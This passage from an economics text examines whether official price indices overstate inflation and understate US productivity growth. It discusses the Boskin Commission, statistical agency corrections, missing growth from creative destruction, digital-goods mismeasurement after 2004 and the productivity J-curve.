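For manufactured goods, the bias was probably larger before 1960 than in the following decades, and it may have risen again since. The case for an even larger bias before 1940 depends on a few products. Cars are the clearest example, because the consumer price index left them out while their price was falling fastest. Hulten's check limits how far back a large bias can go, but it allows for a bias that was small in 1800, large in the age of electricity and cars, and smaller afterwards.

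Medical care could have pushed the total the other way, because health spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to about 17 percent in 2017. If medical price growth was overstated by 1.9 points a year at both dates, the bias would have lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.1 points in 1960 and 0.3 points in 2017. That increase would offset 0.2 points of the slowdown in growth of output per hour, which Gordon puts at 1.2 points a year. The offset would be smaller if the bias was larger when antibiotics and vaccines were spreading.

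## Audits of official price indices

Light, nails and heart attack treatment account for a small part of what people buy, so their price histories aren't enough to estimate the bias in a whole index. Some economists have estimated that bias by going through the consumer price index category by category. Others have inferred it from how fast new businesses take customers from old ones. Most of their estimates fall between half a percentage point and slightly over one percentage point a year. Some suggest that the bias has grown, but not by enough to account for the measured slowdown in productivity growth.

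### The Boskin Commission

The best-known audit arose from a dispute about public spending. American pensions and tax brackets rise with the CPI, so an index that overstates inflation costs the government money. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University and including Robert Gordon, to estimate the error. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

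New goods and better quality accounted for 0.6 points of the 1.1-point overstatement of CPI inflation. Another 0.4 points came from substitution, because the CPI priced a fixed basket even though people buy more chicken and less beef when beef becomes more expensive. The last 0.1 came from shoppers moving to discount stores, because the CPI was calculated as if the lower prices there reflected worse service.

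The commission arrived at the 0.6 points by dividing the CPI into 27 categories, choosing a yearly bias for each and weighting the biases by spending. The table gives some of the larger contributions, calculated from the commission's weights and rates.

| Category | Share of spending, % | Bias, points a year | Contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and hospitals | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.17 |
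| Appliances and electronics | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.12 |
| Shelter | 28.3 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Clothing | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Entertainment goods | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| Food at home, except produce | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Nearly half of the total came from medical services and electronics, which made up only 8 percent of spending.

Some of these rates rest on careful measurement and others on guesswork. For appliances, the commission used Gordon's comparisons of thousands of models. For medical care, it had two studies, of heart attacks and cataract surgery, which each implied a bias of more than 4 points a year, and it chose 3 points to be cautious. For food, it assumed that shoppers would pay 10 percent more to choose from a modern supermarket than from one of thirty years earlier, which comes to 0.3 points a year. For petrol, it allowed 0.25 points a year for the convenience of card readers at the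 pump.

Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics objected that the commission too readily applied findings about one product to another, and that no agency could produce a monthly index this way. The commission's members replied that assuming zero bias for every product nobody had studied would be just as subjective.

The commission applied its rates to 1980 and got a quality bias of 0.49 points, compared with 0.61 in 1996. The bias had grown mainly because the clothing index had stopped understating inflation and households had begun to buy computers. Smaller errors for used cars, air fares and prescription drugs partly offset this increase. However, the commission used a single rate for the whole period in most categories, so it could detect a change only where it had evidence for two dates. Even if correct, an increase of 0.12 points would offset only a tenth of the 1.2-point slowdown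 that Gordon found after 1970.

### What the agencies changed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics made its largest correction in January 1999, when it changed how it averages prices within a narrow category. Suppose one variety of apple rises 60 percent in price and another falls 37.5 percent. The old formula took the simple average of the price ratios, 1.6 and 0.625, which is 1.11, so it showed a rise of 11 percent. If both prices then returned to their starting levels, it showed another rise of 11 percent. The new formula takes the square root of the product of the two ratios, which is 1, so it shows no change in either period. The Bureau adopted it for about 61 percent of consumer spending, which lowered measured annual inflation by about 0.2 percentage points.

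Other changes dealt with quality. Since 1997 the CPI has priced the treatment of particular conditions instead of a day in hospital. The producer price index, which tracks what sellers receive, had made the same switch in 1992. Over the next four years, its hospital component rose 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the CPI's. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, reports that hedonic adjustment slowed the growth of the CPI for computers by about 6.5 percentage points a year. The Bureau then extended the method to televisions, kitchen appliances and college textbooks, where it made little difference and sometimes raised measured inflation.

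Most of these improvements came between 1996 and 2003. Moulton, a former official at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, suggests that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had made the easy changes by then and that its budget was tight.

The Bureau's quality adjustments still leave an important gap, because it normally makes them only when an item in its sample disappears from the shop. Basic phones stayed on sale after the first smartphones appeared, so a basic phone that disappeared was probably replaced in the sample by another basic phone. Smartphones mostly entered when the Bureau renewed its sample, and it does not compare old items with new ones at that point. Uber and Lyft probably entered the same way, in which case the index never compared their fares with taxi fares.

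### Later estimates of the bias

Several economists have repeated the commission's exercise. David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd of the Federal Reserve Board estimated the bias at 0.6 points in a 2001 draft of *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index* and at 0.87 points in the version published two years later. In *The Boskin Commission Report*, Gordon reassessed the commission's work after ten years. Erica Groshen, who had recently led the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and four co-authors estimated the quality bias from health care and information technology in *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases* (2017).

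| Source | What the estimate covers | Total bias, points a year | From new goods and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boskin Commission (1996) | CPI, 1996 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Lebow and Rudd (2001 draft) | CPI | 0.6 | about 0.3 |
| Lebow and Rudd (2003) | CPI | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Gordon (2006) | CPI, 1995–96 | 1.2–1.3 | 0.4 |
| | CPI, 2006 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Groshen and co-authors (2017) | Health care and information technology, 2000–15 | no total | 0.4 |
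| Moulton (2018) | CPI, 2017 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| | Business output, 1996 | 1.08 | no breakdown |
| | Business output, 2017 | 0.65 | no breakdown |

The margins of error are wide. Lebow and Rudd give a range of 0.3 to 1.4 points, which covers nearly every total in the table.

Moulton's estimates for business output are the most relevant to productivity, because some errors in the CPI do not affect GDP. For example, the CPI still uses a fixed basket for broad categories, which Moulton thinks adds about 0.25 points a year to measured inflation. Since 1996, the GDP statistics have used a formula that avoids this problem. His business-output estimates also include investment goods and trade. The bias for information-technology equipment has grown, but firms spend a smaller share on this equipment, so it adds less to the total bias than it used to.

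If the bias in output growth did fall from 1.08 to 0.65 points, better statistics have made recent growth look faster relative to earlier growth. If true growth were 2.5 percent every year, official growth would be 1.42 percent with the older methods and 1.85 percent with the newer ones, an apparent acceleration of 0.43 points.

The distortion in today's figures is probably smaller. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected its averaging formula, the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised its GDP figures back to 1978, when the faulty formula came into use. This revision removes about 0.15 of the 0.43 points. Part of the remaining fall may reflect a change of source, because Moulton took his 1996 estimate of quality bias from the Boskin Commission and based his 2017 estimate on Lebow and Rudd. Gordon, who assessed both dates himself, thought better methods had reduced the quality bias by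 only about 0.1 points.

The 2015 economics blog post *Are we overestimating inflation again*, from Money and Banking, argued that the upward bias in measured annual inflation had begun to grow as technology brought new goods and services. It suggested that the bias had risen by perhaps a quarter of a percentage point since the mid-2000s, after falling by up to half a point in the preceding decade. Even on this view, the bias was no larger in 2015 than in 1996.

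### Errors in the other direction

Some errors make official figures overstate growth, for example in clothing. Suppose a shop marks a $50 dress down to $30 at the end of the season and then replaces it with an equally good one at $50. If the statistician records the old dress's fall to $30 but treats the new one as a separate product, the index falls by 40 percent and never recovers, although shoppers pay the same prices every year.

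Gordon concluded from Sears catalogues that the CPI for clothing was roughly right between 1914 and 1947, but understated inflation by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year from 1947 to 1988. Better methods may have removed the error since then.

Rents matter more because shelter has the largest weight in the CPI, which also uses rents to estimate the housing costs of homeowners. Gordon and Todd vanGoethem found that the index understated rent increases by about one percentage point a year between 1914 and 2003. The error was largest in the first decades after the Second World War and had fallen to about a third of a point by 1995–2003. The Boskin Commission had noticed the same problem in the spending of working-class families, who spent four times as much on rent in 1973 as in 1950, while the CPI for rent less than doubled. The gap was more than 3 percentage points a year, and better housing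 explains part of it, but probably not all.

These findings help the case for hidden acceleration. If the CPI understated some price increases after the war and later stopped doing so, its net upward bias has grown. At 1995 spending weights, the end of the clothing error adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to the bias, and the reduction in the rent error adds about 0.2. True consumption growth would then have slowed by about 0.3 points less than the official figures show. The effect on business productivity is much smaller, because that series excludes owner-occupied housing. The findings also count against Gordon's later claim that the statistics missed more progress before 1970 than they do now, although clothing and rents are only part of his evidence.

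Some economists have argued that the Bureau's quality adjustments are too generous. Brent Moulton and Karin Moses calculated that these adjustments took about 1.8 percentage points off measured inflation in 1995. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, some economists thought the Bureau might be overstating quality improvements by as much as the Boskin Commission believed it was understating them.

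Gordon replied that nearly all of the 1.8 points came from cases where the Bureau had replaced a missing item without judging its quality. If a large pot of yogurt replaces a small one, the procedure treats the price difference as a difference in quality, even though the yogurt is no better. Without the most extreme replacements, the figure drops to 0.3 points.

A better example of excessive adjustment is the Bureau's treatment of pollution controls on cars, which it counted as an improvement in quality from 1971 to 1998. This lowered measured inflation for new cars by 1.2 percentage points a year between 1967 and 1985, although buyers paid more and the benefit of cleaner air went to everyone. The Boskin Commission judged that this error roughly offset the opposite error of not adjusting for cars lasting longer.

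Hedonic indices can also overstate progress. Diewert and colleagues describe work by Robert Feenstra and Christopher Knittel, who argued that people buy more computing power than they initially need because they expect software to become more demanding. A hedonic index counts the unused power as an immediate gain. In the late 1990s, the standard index fell by 51 percent a year, while Feenstra and Knittel's two alternatives fell by 14 and 38 percent. Over the next two years, the standard index fell more slowly than the alternatives, largely reversing the difference. Errors of this kind affect the timing of measured progress more than its total.

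### Growth missed when new producers replace old ones

An audit by category requires someone to have studied each product. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) instead estimates one kind of bias for nearly all private American business. The bias arises from creative destruction, in which a better product from a new producer drives out an old one. When the old product disappears, statisticians often impute its price change from products that survived. But those products survived partly because nobody had come up with anything much better, so their quality-adjusted prices have probably risen faster than average.

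In an example from the paper, 80 percent of products do not improve, and their prices rise by 4 percent. Existing makers improve another 10 percent, and new makers replace the remaining 10 percent with better products. Quality-adjusted prices fall by 6 percent in both these groups, so true inflation is 2 percent. A statistician who ignores the replaced products and averages the rest gets 2.9 percent. If spending grows by 4 percent, real growth is 2 percent, but the official figure is 1.1 percent.

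Nobody observes the quality of every new product, but customers reveal something about it when they switch. If surviving producers lose market share, their products must have become worse value than the new ones. Aghion and colleagues show that

missing growth = ln(S₀ ÷ S₁) ÷ (σ − 1),

where S₀ is the survivors' market share in the first year, S₁ is their share in the second, ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily customers switch when relative prices change.

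Suppose that businesses open in both years had 98 percent of the market in the first year and 97 percent in the second. Businesses about to close had the rest in the first year, and newcomers had the rest in the second. The logarithm of 0.98 ÷ 0.97 is 0.0103, and dividing this by σ − 1 gives the growth that the statistics missed. That is about 1 percentage point if σ is 2, 0.5 points if σ is 3 and 0.26 points if σ is 5. The estimate falls as σ rises because customers who switch easily will do so for a small improvement.

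Aghion and colleagues applied the formula to census records of every private nonfarm workplace with at least one employee. They measured market share by employment and counted a new workplace only after five years, to give it time to grow. They based σ on estimates of how far prices exceed costs in each industry, since a firm whose customers switch easily cannot charge much more than its costs.

| Period | Measured TFP growth, % a year | Missing growth, points a year | Corrected growth, % a year |
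|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–95 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–13 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| 1983–2013 | 1.87 | 0.54 | 2.41 |

The measured rates are higher than the TFP figures given earlier because the paper adds the contribution of research and rescales TFP as if all progress made labour more productive.

Including missing growth raises average growth by more than a quarter but hardly alters how growth changed over time. Between the last two periods, measured growth fell by 1.70 points and missing growth rose by 0.17, which offsets a tenth of the slowdown. Average missing growth rises to 0.72 points a year if customers switch less readily than the main estimate assumes, so that σ − 1 is 25 percent lower in every industry, and falls to 0.43 if σ − 1 is 25 percent higher. Neither change makes much difference to the slowdown.

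The choice of data matters more. When Aghion and colleagues measured market share by payroll instead of employment, they found that missing growth rose from 0.31 percentage points in 1996–2005 to 0.73 in 2006–13. This increase would offset about a quarter of the slowdown.

Hotels and restaurants account for 34 percent of the missing growth and shops for another 29 percent, while manufacturing contributes only 2 percent. The likely reason is the spread of national chains. A new branch of a popular restaurant benefits people who live nearby, but it is not what people usually mean when they say the statistics miss technological progress. Missing growth in the information sector rose sharply, to 1.9 percentage points a year after 2005, but the sector employs so few people that it added only 0.04 percentage points to the total.

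Even the figure for shops is uncertain. Aghion and colleagues checked it against Visa card spending data, which show how much farther customers will travel to reach the shop they prefer. Shoppers switched between shops more readily than the first estimate implied. Using the resulting higher elasticities of substitution lowers the combined contribution of shops and restaurants from 0.30 to 0.23 percentage points a year.

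The method assumes that a workplace adds no new products after its first five years, and that statisticians correctly measure the improvements producers make to their own products. Both assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The method also attributes every gain in market share to better value, so it would count a chain's growth as progress even if the chain grew because the local population did. For health care, construction and education, the data on prices and costs implied that customers would switch for the slightest advantage, so missing growth in those sectors is zero by assumption. The Boskin Commission found its largest source of quality bias in health care.

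The paper's second estimate allows existing workplaces to introduce new products. It comes from a model of how firms grow, shrink and close, with the rates of different kinds of innovation set to fit the data best. Estimated missing growth is 1.25 percentage points a year in 1983–93, 1.13 in 1993–2003 and 0.60 in 2003–13. By this estimate, the bias roughly halved between the last two periods, and true growth slowed by 1.5 points instead of the measured 1.0. The fall may reflect a decline in the number of new firms, which affects this estimate more than one based on workplaces. One method shows a small rise in missing growth and the other a large fall, so the evidence from creative destruction gives little support to a hidden acceleration.

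Adding the half point from creative destruction to the biases in the earlier table would count some gains twice. Aghion and colleagues think this half point comes on top of the quality bias that the Boskin Commission emphasised, but the commission's total already includes something for new shops and new products.

### Indices built from sales records

Shops now record the price and quantity of everything they sell. With these records, a statistician can include a new product from its first week on sale and weight it by how much of it people buy. Since 2022, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has based its index for new cars on sales records from the research company J.D. Power.

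An early study by Jerry Hausman and Ephraim Leibtag used the recorded food purchases of a panel of American households to measure the effect of discount stores. Supercentres and warehouse clubs charged about 27 percent less than traditional supermarkets, and by 2003 they had a quarter of the market. According to Diewert and colleagues, Hausman and Leibtag concluded that the CPI overstated inflation for food at home by 0.32 to 0.42 percentage points a year. Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics later found that much of the price difference reflected differences in quality, so the error may be smaller.

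In *Product Creation and Destruction* (2010), Christian Broda and David Weinstein used barcodes to track products as they entered and left the shops. They assumed that a product's quality stays fixed as long as its barcode does, and inferred the value of new products from the market share those products gained. They found a bias of 0.8 points a year, mostly for groceries and other packaged goods. This is probably too high, because they assumed the Bureau makes no allowance for quality when a producer improves its own product. For similar shops, Aghion and colleagues found 0.43 points, but they counted only the gains from new outlets.

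The estimates by Broda and Weinstein and by Aghion and colleagues depend on the elasticity of substitution. Hedonic indices do not, but they need data on each product's characteristics. Analysts used to collect these data by hand, and machine learning removes much of that work. In *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (2023), Patrick Bajari, Victor Chernozhukov and co-authors used neural networks to convert the descriptions and photographs of clothes sold by Amazon into numbers and to predict prices from them. The predictions explained 80 to 90 percent of the variation in price. A model this accurate can estimate what a new coat would have cost last year and what a discontinued one would cost now, so the index can cover every product, not only those on sale in both years.

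An older study of televisions shows how much this could matter. Moulton and two colleagues at the Bureau calculated a hedonic index covering every set in the CPI sample between 1993 and 1997, which fell by 5.7 percent a year. When they adjusted for quality only after a set had disappeared from the shop, as the Bureau does, the index fell by 3.6 percent a year, almost the same as with no hedonic adjustment. Most of the improvement came from larger and sharper sets that went on sale alongside the old ones.

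*Quality Adjustment at Scale* (2023), by Gabriel Ehrlich, John Haltiwanger and co-authors, compares several methods of quality adjustment on large sets of sales records and finds substantial adjustments for food as well as for high-tech goods. Conventional indices may therefore miss improvements even in categories where the Boskin Commission had little more than guesses to rely on.

Sales records cover packaged goods and electronics best, and restaurants and medical care much less well. They also go back only a few decades, so researchers cannot use them to estimate the bias in 1955. A larger estimate of today's bias would therefore not by itself be evidence that the bias has grown.

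## Does mismeasurement explain the slowdown after 2004?

Measured productivity growth in the United States fell by more than half after 2004, as smartphones, social networks and online video were reaching most households. Some people concluded that the statistics were missing the benefits. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told the Wall Street Journal in 2015 that people underrated what was happening in Silicon Valley because they had no good way to measure it. Jan Hatzius and Kris Dawsey of Goldman Sachs made a similar case in a research note that year. The Harvard economist Martin Feldstein thought both the long-run growth rate and its recent fall should be re-examined. He believed the official productivity growth rate of 2.0 percent a year over the previous sixty years "may be a substantial underestimate".

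A sixty-year underestimate cannot by itself explain a change in 2004. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) describes two ways the error could have grown. Prices may reflect a smaller part of what new products are worth to their users than they did before 2004, as with a free map on a phone. Or the deflators may have started to miss more of the improvement in products people pay for. Researchers have checked both possibilities in detail.

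### Correcting the prices of digital goods

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) looked for areas where measurement could plausibly have worsened, and corrected the figures both before and after 2004. Published growth in output per hour in the business sector fell from 3.26 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.44 percent in 2004–14, a slowdown of 1.82 points. The table gives the effect of each correction on annual growth, in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means the correction makes the slowdown larger.

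| Correction | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, communications equipment and chips | +0.27 | +0.13 | −0.14 |
| Software and specialised equipment | +0.11 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Other intangible investment | +0.11 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Quality of internet access | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Online shopping | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Globalisation | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
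| Fracking | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Free services paid for by advertising | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +0.42 | +0.29 | −0.13 |

With all the corrections, growth falls from 3.68 percent to 1.73 percent, so the slowdown is 1.95 points instead of 1.82.

Errors in hardware prices lowered measured growth by less after 2004, even though the errors themselves grew. Between 1995 and 2004, the official price index for computers fell by 19 percent a year and the corrected one by 27 percent, a gap of 8 points. In the following decade they fell by 7 and 19 percent a year, a gap of 12 points. But GDP counts only what a country produces, and by then most computers came from abroad. American production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. An error of 8 points on 2.9 percent of output lowers measured growth by 0.23 points a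 year, while an error of 12 points on 0.5 percent lowers it by only 0.06. The estimates in the table differ somewhat because they cover each whole period and use separate errors for each type of equipment.

The official price figures for personal computers were hard to believe. After 2010 the quality-adjusted index moved almost exactly in line with the average price of a machine, which would mean that computers had stopped improving. Byrne and colleagues trace part of the problem to imports. The import price index fell 14 percentage points a year more slowly than the index for American-made computers. If both indexes were right, imported computers would have become steadily more expensive relative to domestic ones while imports rose from 50 to 90 percent of the market.

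Software prices are harder to measure because nobody observes a market price for a program that a company writes for its own use, so Byrne and colleagues had to assume how far its true price had fallen. In a test designed to favour the mismeasurement hypothesis, they also assumed that software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than measured after 2004, but not before. This added only 0.1 percentage points to growth in output per hour. Still, they are less confident in the corrected indices for recent years, because software and specialised equipment, which have the weakest price data, had come to make up 68 percent of investment in information technology.

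The corrections for globalisation and fracking slightly support the hypothesis that mismeasurement explains the slowdown. When an American firm switches from a domestic supplier to a cheaper Chinese one, the import price index doesn't capture the saving. Statisticians then understate real imports and overstate GDP. This happened most around 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization, so it inflated growth before the slowdown. Fracking made it worthwhile to drill in poorer rock. An index that isn't adjusted for the falling quality of the deposits understates how much drilling technology has improved.

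Counting free services differently barely changes the total. National accountants treat a search engine or social network as they have long treated broadcast television, as a supplier of advertising to other businesses. An alternative is to treat the service as something users receive in exchange for watching advertisements, and to add it to household consumption. Doing this for print, broadcasting and the internet together raises the level of American GDP by about 0.5 percent, but it hardly affects growth because advertising has always been a small and fairly stable share of the economy. Users get a larger benefit from the hours they spend online. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate equivalent to 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, but class this benefit as leisure that people produce with their own time, like a game of football in the park.

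### Where the slowdown happened

If worsening measurement caused the slowdown, it should be concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure, such as health care and finance. Byrne and colleagues found instead that TFP growth slowed most clearly in wholesale and retail trade and in other industries with relatively good data, including manufacturing outside electronics. The badly measured industries contributed more to TFP growth in 2007–13 than they had before.

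Spending also shifted towards badly measured industries, but this explains little of the slowdown. When Byrne and colleagues recalculated TFP with every industry's weight fixed at its 1987 level, the slowdown was almost the same. The badly measured industries' share of business output rose by about 10 percentage points between 1987 and 2013. Their measured TFP growth was about zero, compared with 2 percent a year in the well-measured industries, so a shift of that size should eventually lower total growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. Only about half of the shift came after 1998.

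### Why the corrections change TFP even less

As with Gordon's indices for business equipment, correcting the price of computers raises the growth of capital as well as output. Once the stock of equipment has had time to adjust,

change in TFP growth = (share of investment in output − share of capital in income) × error.

Both shares refer to the mismeasured equipment, and the formula assumes that all of this equipment is made domestically. Suppose firms spend 3 percent of output on computers, computers earn 4 percent of income, and their quality grows 10 percentage points a year faster than measured. Correcting for this raises output growth by 0.3 points and the contribution of capital by 0.4, so TFP growth falls by 0.1. Capital normally earns more than firms invest in it, so the correction usually lowers TFP growth in the long run. The correction can raise TFP growth at first, because new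 investment adds to output immediately but to the capital stock only gradually.

Published TFP growth fell by 1.33 percentage points after 2004. Correcting the measurement of hardware, software and other intangibles increases the fall to 1.37 points. The remaining corrections in the table, mainly for globalisation and fracking, reduce it to about 1.2 points.

### Microprocessors and other goods that firms sell to each other

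The most striking error in official high-tech prices concerns microprocessors, which few consumers buy directly. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel built a new price index for desktop microprocessors, which fell by 42 percent a year between 2009 and 2013, while the closest official index fell by 6 percent, according to VoxEU's *The productivity slowdown is even more puzzling than you think*. Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope* reports that microprocessors made up about half of American chip shipments.

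Byrne, Oliner and Sichel traced the error to a change in how Intel set its prices. Intel used to cut the price of an older chip when a better one appeared, and a price index that followed each model separately recorded the cut. In the mid-2000s Intel began to leave old list prices alone, so the index showed almost no change even though buyers got more performance for their money by moving to the new chip. The researchers instead compared the prices of chips soon after launch and adjusted for their scores on standard performance tests. They concluded that fears of fading innovation in the chip industry were unwarranted.

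An error of 36 points a year for chips doesn't change the productivity figures much, because chips are an intermediate good, one that firms use up in making something else. Suppose a chip maker sells $20 of chips to a computer maker, which turns them into a $100 computer. The chip maker contributes $20 to GDP and the computer maker $80. If the chips are 10 percent better than the statistics show, the chip maker's real output rises to $22. But the computer maker also used $22 of chips, so its contribution falls to $78, and the total is still $100.

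The correction therefore moves productivity growth from the computer industry to the chip industry. If the finished computer is also better than the statistics show, that is a separate error in the price of computers, which the hardware correction above already covers. Foreign trade is an exception, because correcting for better chips raises measured GDP when the chips are exported and lowers it when they are imported, but American trade in chips was roughly in balance.

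Faster progress in chips also didn't carry over fully to the equipment that contains them. Even on the corrected index, computers improved more slowly after 2004 than during the boom, although communications equipment kept up its pace. The corrected price index for all investment in information technology fell by about 9 percent a year in 1995–2004 and by about 4 percent a year in 2004–14. The official index fell by 6 percent a year and then by 1 percent. The corrected figures show faster progress than the official ones in both decades, but about the same slowdown.

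### How much output would have to be missing

Syverson approached the question from the other end and asked how much output the statistics would have to be missing. In nonfarm business, output per hour grew by 0.711 percent a quarter in 1995–2004 and by 0.330 percent from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. The difference of 0.381 percent, compounded over 43 quarters, comes to

1.00381⁴³ = 1.178,

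so output would have been 17.8 percent higher without the slowdown. Applied to the whole of GDP, that is $3.2 trillion a year. Syverson preferred a more cautious figure of $2.7 trillion, based on a slightly smaller slowdown for the economy as a whole. It works out at $8,400 for every American. In slides from later in 2016, Syverson put the loss at about $3 trillion.

The benefits people get without paying for them would have to have grown by $8,400 a person between 2004 and 2015 to explain the whole slowdown. Syverson tested this explanation in four ways.

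**Other countries.** Growth in output per hour slowed in 29 of the 30 rich countries with suitable data, the exception being Spain. Average growth fell from 2.6 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.4 percent in 2005–14. If the statistics are missing growth from digital products, the slowdown should look worst in the countries that use or produce the most of them. Syverson found no such pattern, whether he measured digital intensity by household broadband access or by the size of a country's technology industries. His later figures, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022), show slowdowns in 27 of 32 countries.

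The test compares only about 25 countries, so its results are imprecise. He estimates that annual productivity growth slowed by an extra 0.03 percentage points in a country where the share of households with broadband was 30 percentage points higher. The margin of error is about half a point either way, which doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The results for the size of technology industries are even less precise.

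**The value of the internet.** Many of the new services need an internet connection, so the benefit people get from being online should include most of the benefit from these services. Syverson updated several published estimates of this consumer surplus to 2015. Most were between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. The largest by far, which is based on the value of the time people spend online, gives an increase of $842 billion since 2004. That is 31 percent of the missing $2.7 trillion, even with Syverson's generous assumptions.

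**The size of digital industries.** Syverson combined computer and electronics manufacturing, computer services, and the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and broadcasting. These industries produced 7.7 percent of GDP in 2004. Their measured real output grew by 64 percent over the next eleven years, to $1.4 trillion. If they had produced the missing $2.7 trillion as well, their output would have grown to nearly five times its 2004 level, and output per worker would have risen by 363 percent. By comparison, output per worker in durable goods manufacturing, the fastest-growing major sector during the boom of 1995–2004, rose by 83 percent in that period.

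Technology can also raise output in the industries that buy it, so Syverson repeated the calculation using the digital industries' total sales. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, those sales would have had to triple in real terms, but measured sales rose only 40 percent. The calculation provides little evidence about errors unrelated to digital goods, such as those in medical care.

**Income and spending.** Total income in an economy should equal the value of what it produces, but statisticians estimate the two from different sources and get slightly different answers. After 2004 measured income exceeded GDP by an average of 0.4 percent. Perhaps firms were paying people to make things that they then gave away, so the wages appeared in the statistics but the products did not. But Syverson points out that the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom. Labour's share of income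 also fell after 2004 while profits rose, which does not fit this explanation either.

This last check is weak evidence either way, because giving products away should not open a gap between income and GDP. A company that pays $100 in wages to build a free app also makes a $100 loss on it, so total income does not rise.

Syverson did not consider any one of the tests conclusive, but he thought that together they made it likely that much or most of the slowdown was real. Daron Acemoglu reached a similar view in a Kent Clark Center poll of economists, writing that "productivity has always been mismeasured" and that he saw no compelling evidence of the problem getting worse.

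### The productivity J-curve

The strongest remaining argument comes partly from Syverson himself. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) accepts that free services and poor price indices probably explain little of the slowdown. It focuses on investment that the accounts don't record as investment. A company that buys new computers also has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work, which can cost more than the machines. This creates intangible capital, a lasting asset that the statistics mostly leave out.

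A hypothetical company has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and design a better way of working. Each worker-year spent on this yields 0.2 extra units in every following year. For simplicity, the new methods never wear out, and technology in the wider sense does not change.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers building new methods | Measured output | Measured productivity growth, % | Output including new methods |
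|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | −10 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 92 | +2 | 102 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 104 | +13 | 104 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 104 | 0 | 104 |

In year 2 the company looks 10 percent less productive because part of its workers' output is not measured, although they are working as well as before. In year 4 its measured productivity jumps, mostly because ten workers go back to making goods and partly because the company earns a return on an asset that nobody recorded. True TFP growth is zero throughout, but measured TFP first falls and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

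Changes in hidden investment cause the error in measured growth. If a company always kept ten workers developing new methods, its measured output would be too low every year, but its measured growth would eventually be right. Hidden investment can explain a decade of slow growth only if it keeps rising faster than the stock of hidden capital it has built up.

Economists cannot observe this investment, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors infer it from share prices. Suppose companies with an extra $1 of software are worth an extra $3 on the stock market. The method treats the other $2 as the value of the training and reorganisation that went with the software. This assumes that investors value companies correctly. But a high share price can also reflect monopoly power or optimism, and well-run companies may buy more software and also be worth more for other reasons.

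The published version of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting the intangibles connected with hardware and software raises the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official figure. Whether this affects the slowdown depends on when the gap built up. If all of it arose in the thirteen years after 2004, official figures understated TFP growth by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would explain most of the slowdown. If it built up evenly over forty years, they understated growth by about 0.4 points a year both before and after 2004, and the slowdown is unchanged. The truth is probably in between, since companies were already investing heavily in computers in the 1990s.

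Byrne and colleagues used estimates of intangible investment based mainly on company spending, including spending on training, branding and reorganisation. In those data, the missing investment added 0.11 percentage points to growth in output per hour before 2004 and nothing afterwards (see the table of corrections). The two methods therefore give different results for the years after 2004, which matter most here.

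### A test in five countries

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the stock-market method to listed companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan between 2006 and 2020. They estimate that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year because of software, and by up to 1.6 points when they add research and organisational capital. The error is much smaller for Europe and Japan. They suggest this is because companies there relied on American software and were reluctant to reorganise.

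These are large numbers for the United States, but they are peaks, not averages over the whole period. The data begin in 2006, so they cannot show whether the error was smaller during the boom. Some methodological choices favor the hypothesis. Where a country's own data implied that an asset was worth less to investors than it cost, Bounfour and colleagues replaced the result with the average for all five countries, because they considered negative hidden investment implausible.

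The international comparison weakens the case that the J-curve explains the slowdown in general. Productivity growth also fell in Europe and Japan, where companies do not seem to have been making much hidden investment. Hidden investment could still account for part of the American slowdown if other causes were at work elsewhere, but then the similar timing in so many countries would be a coincidence.

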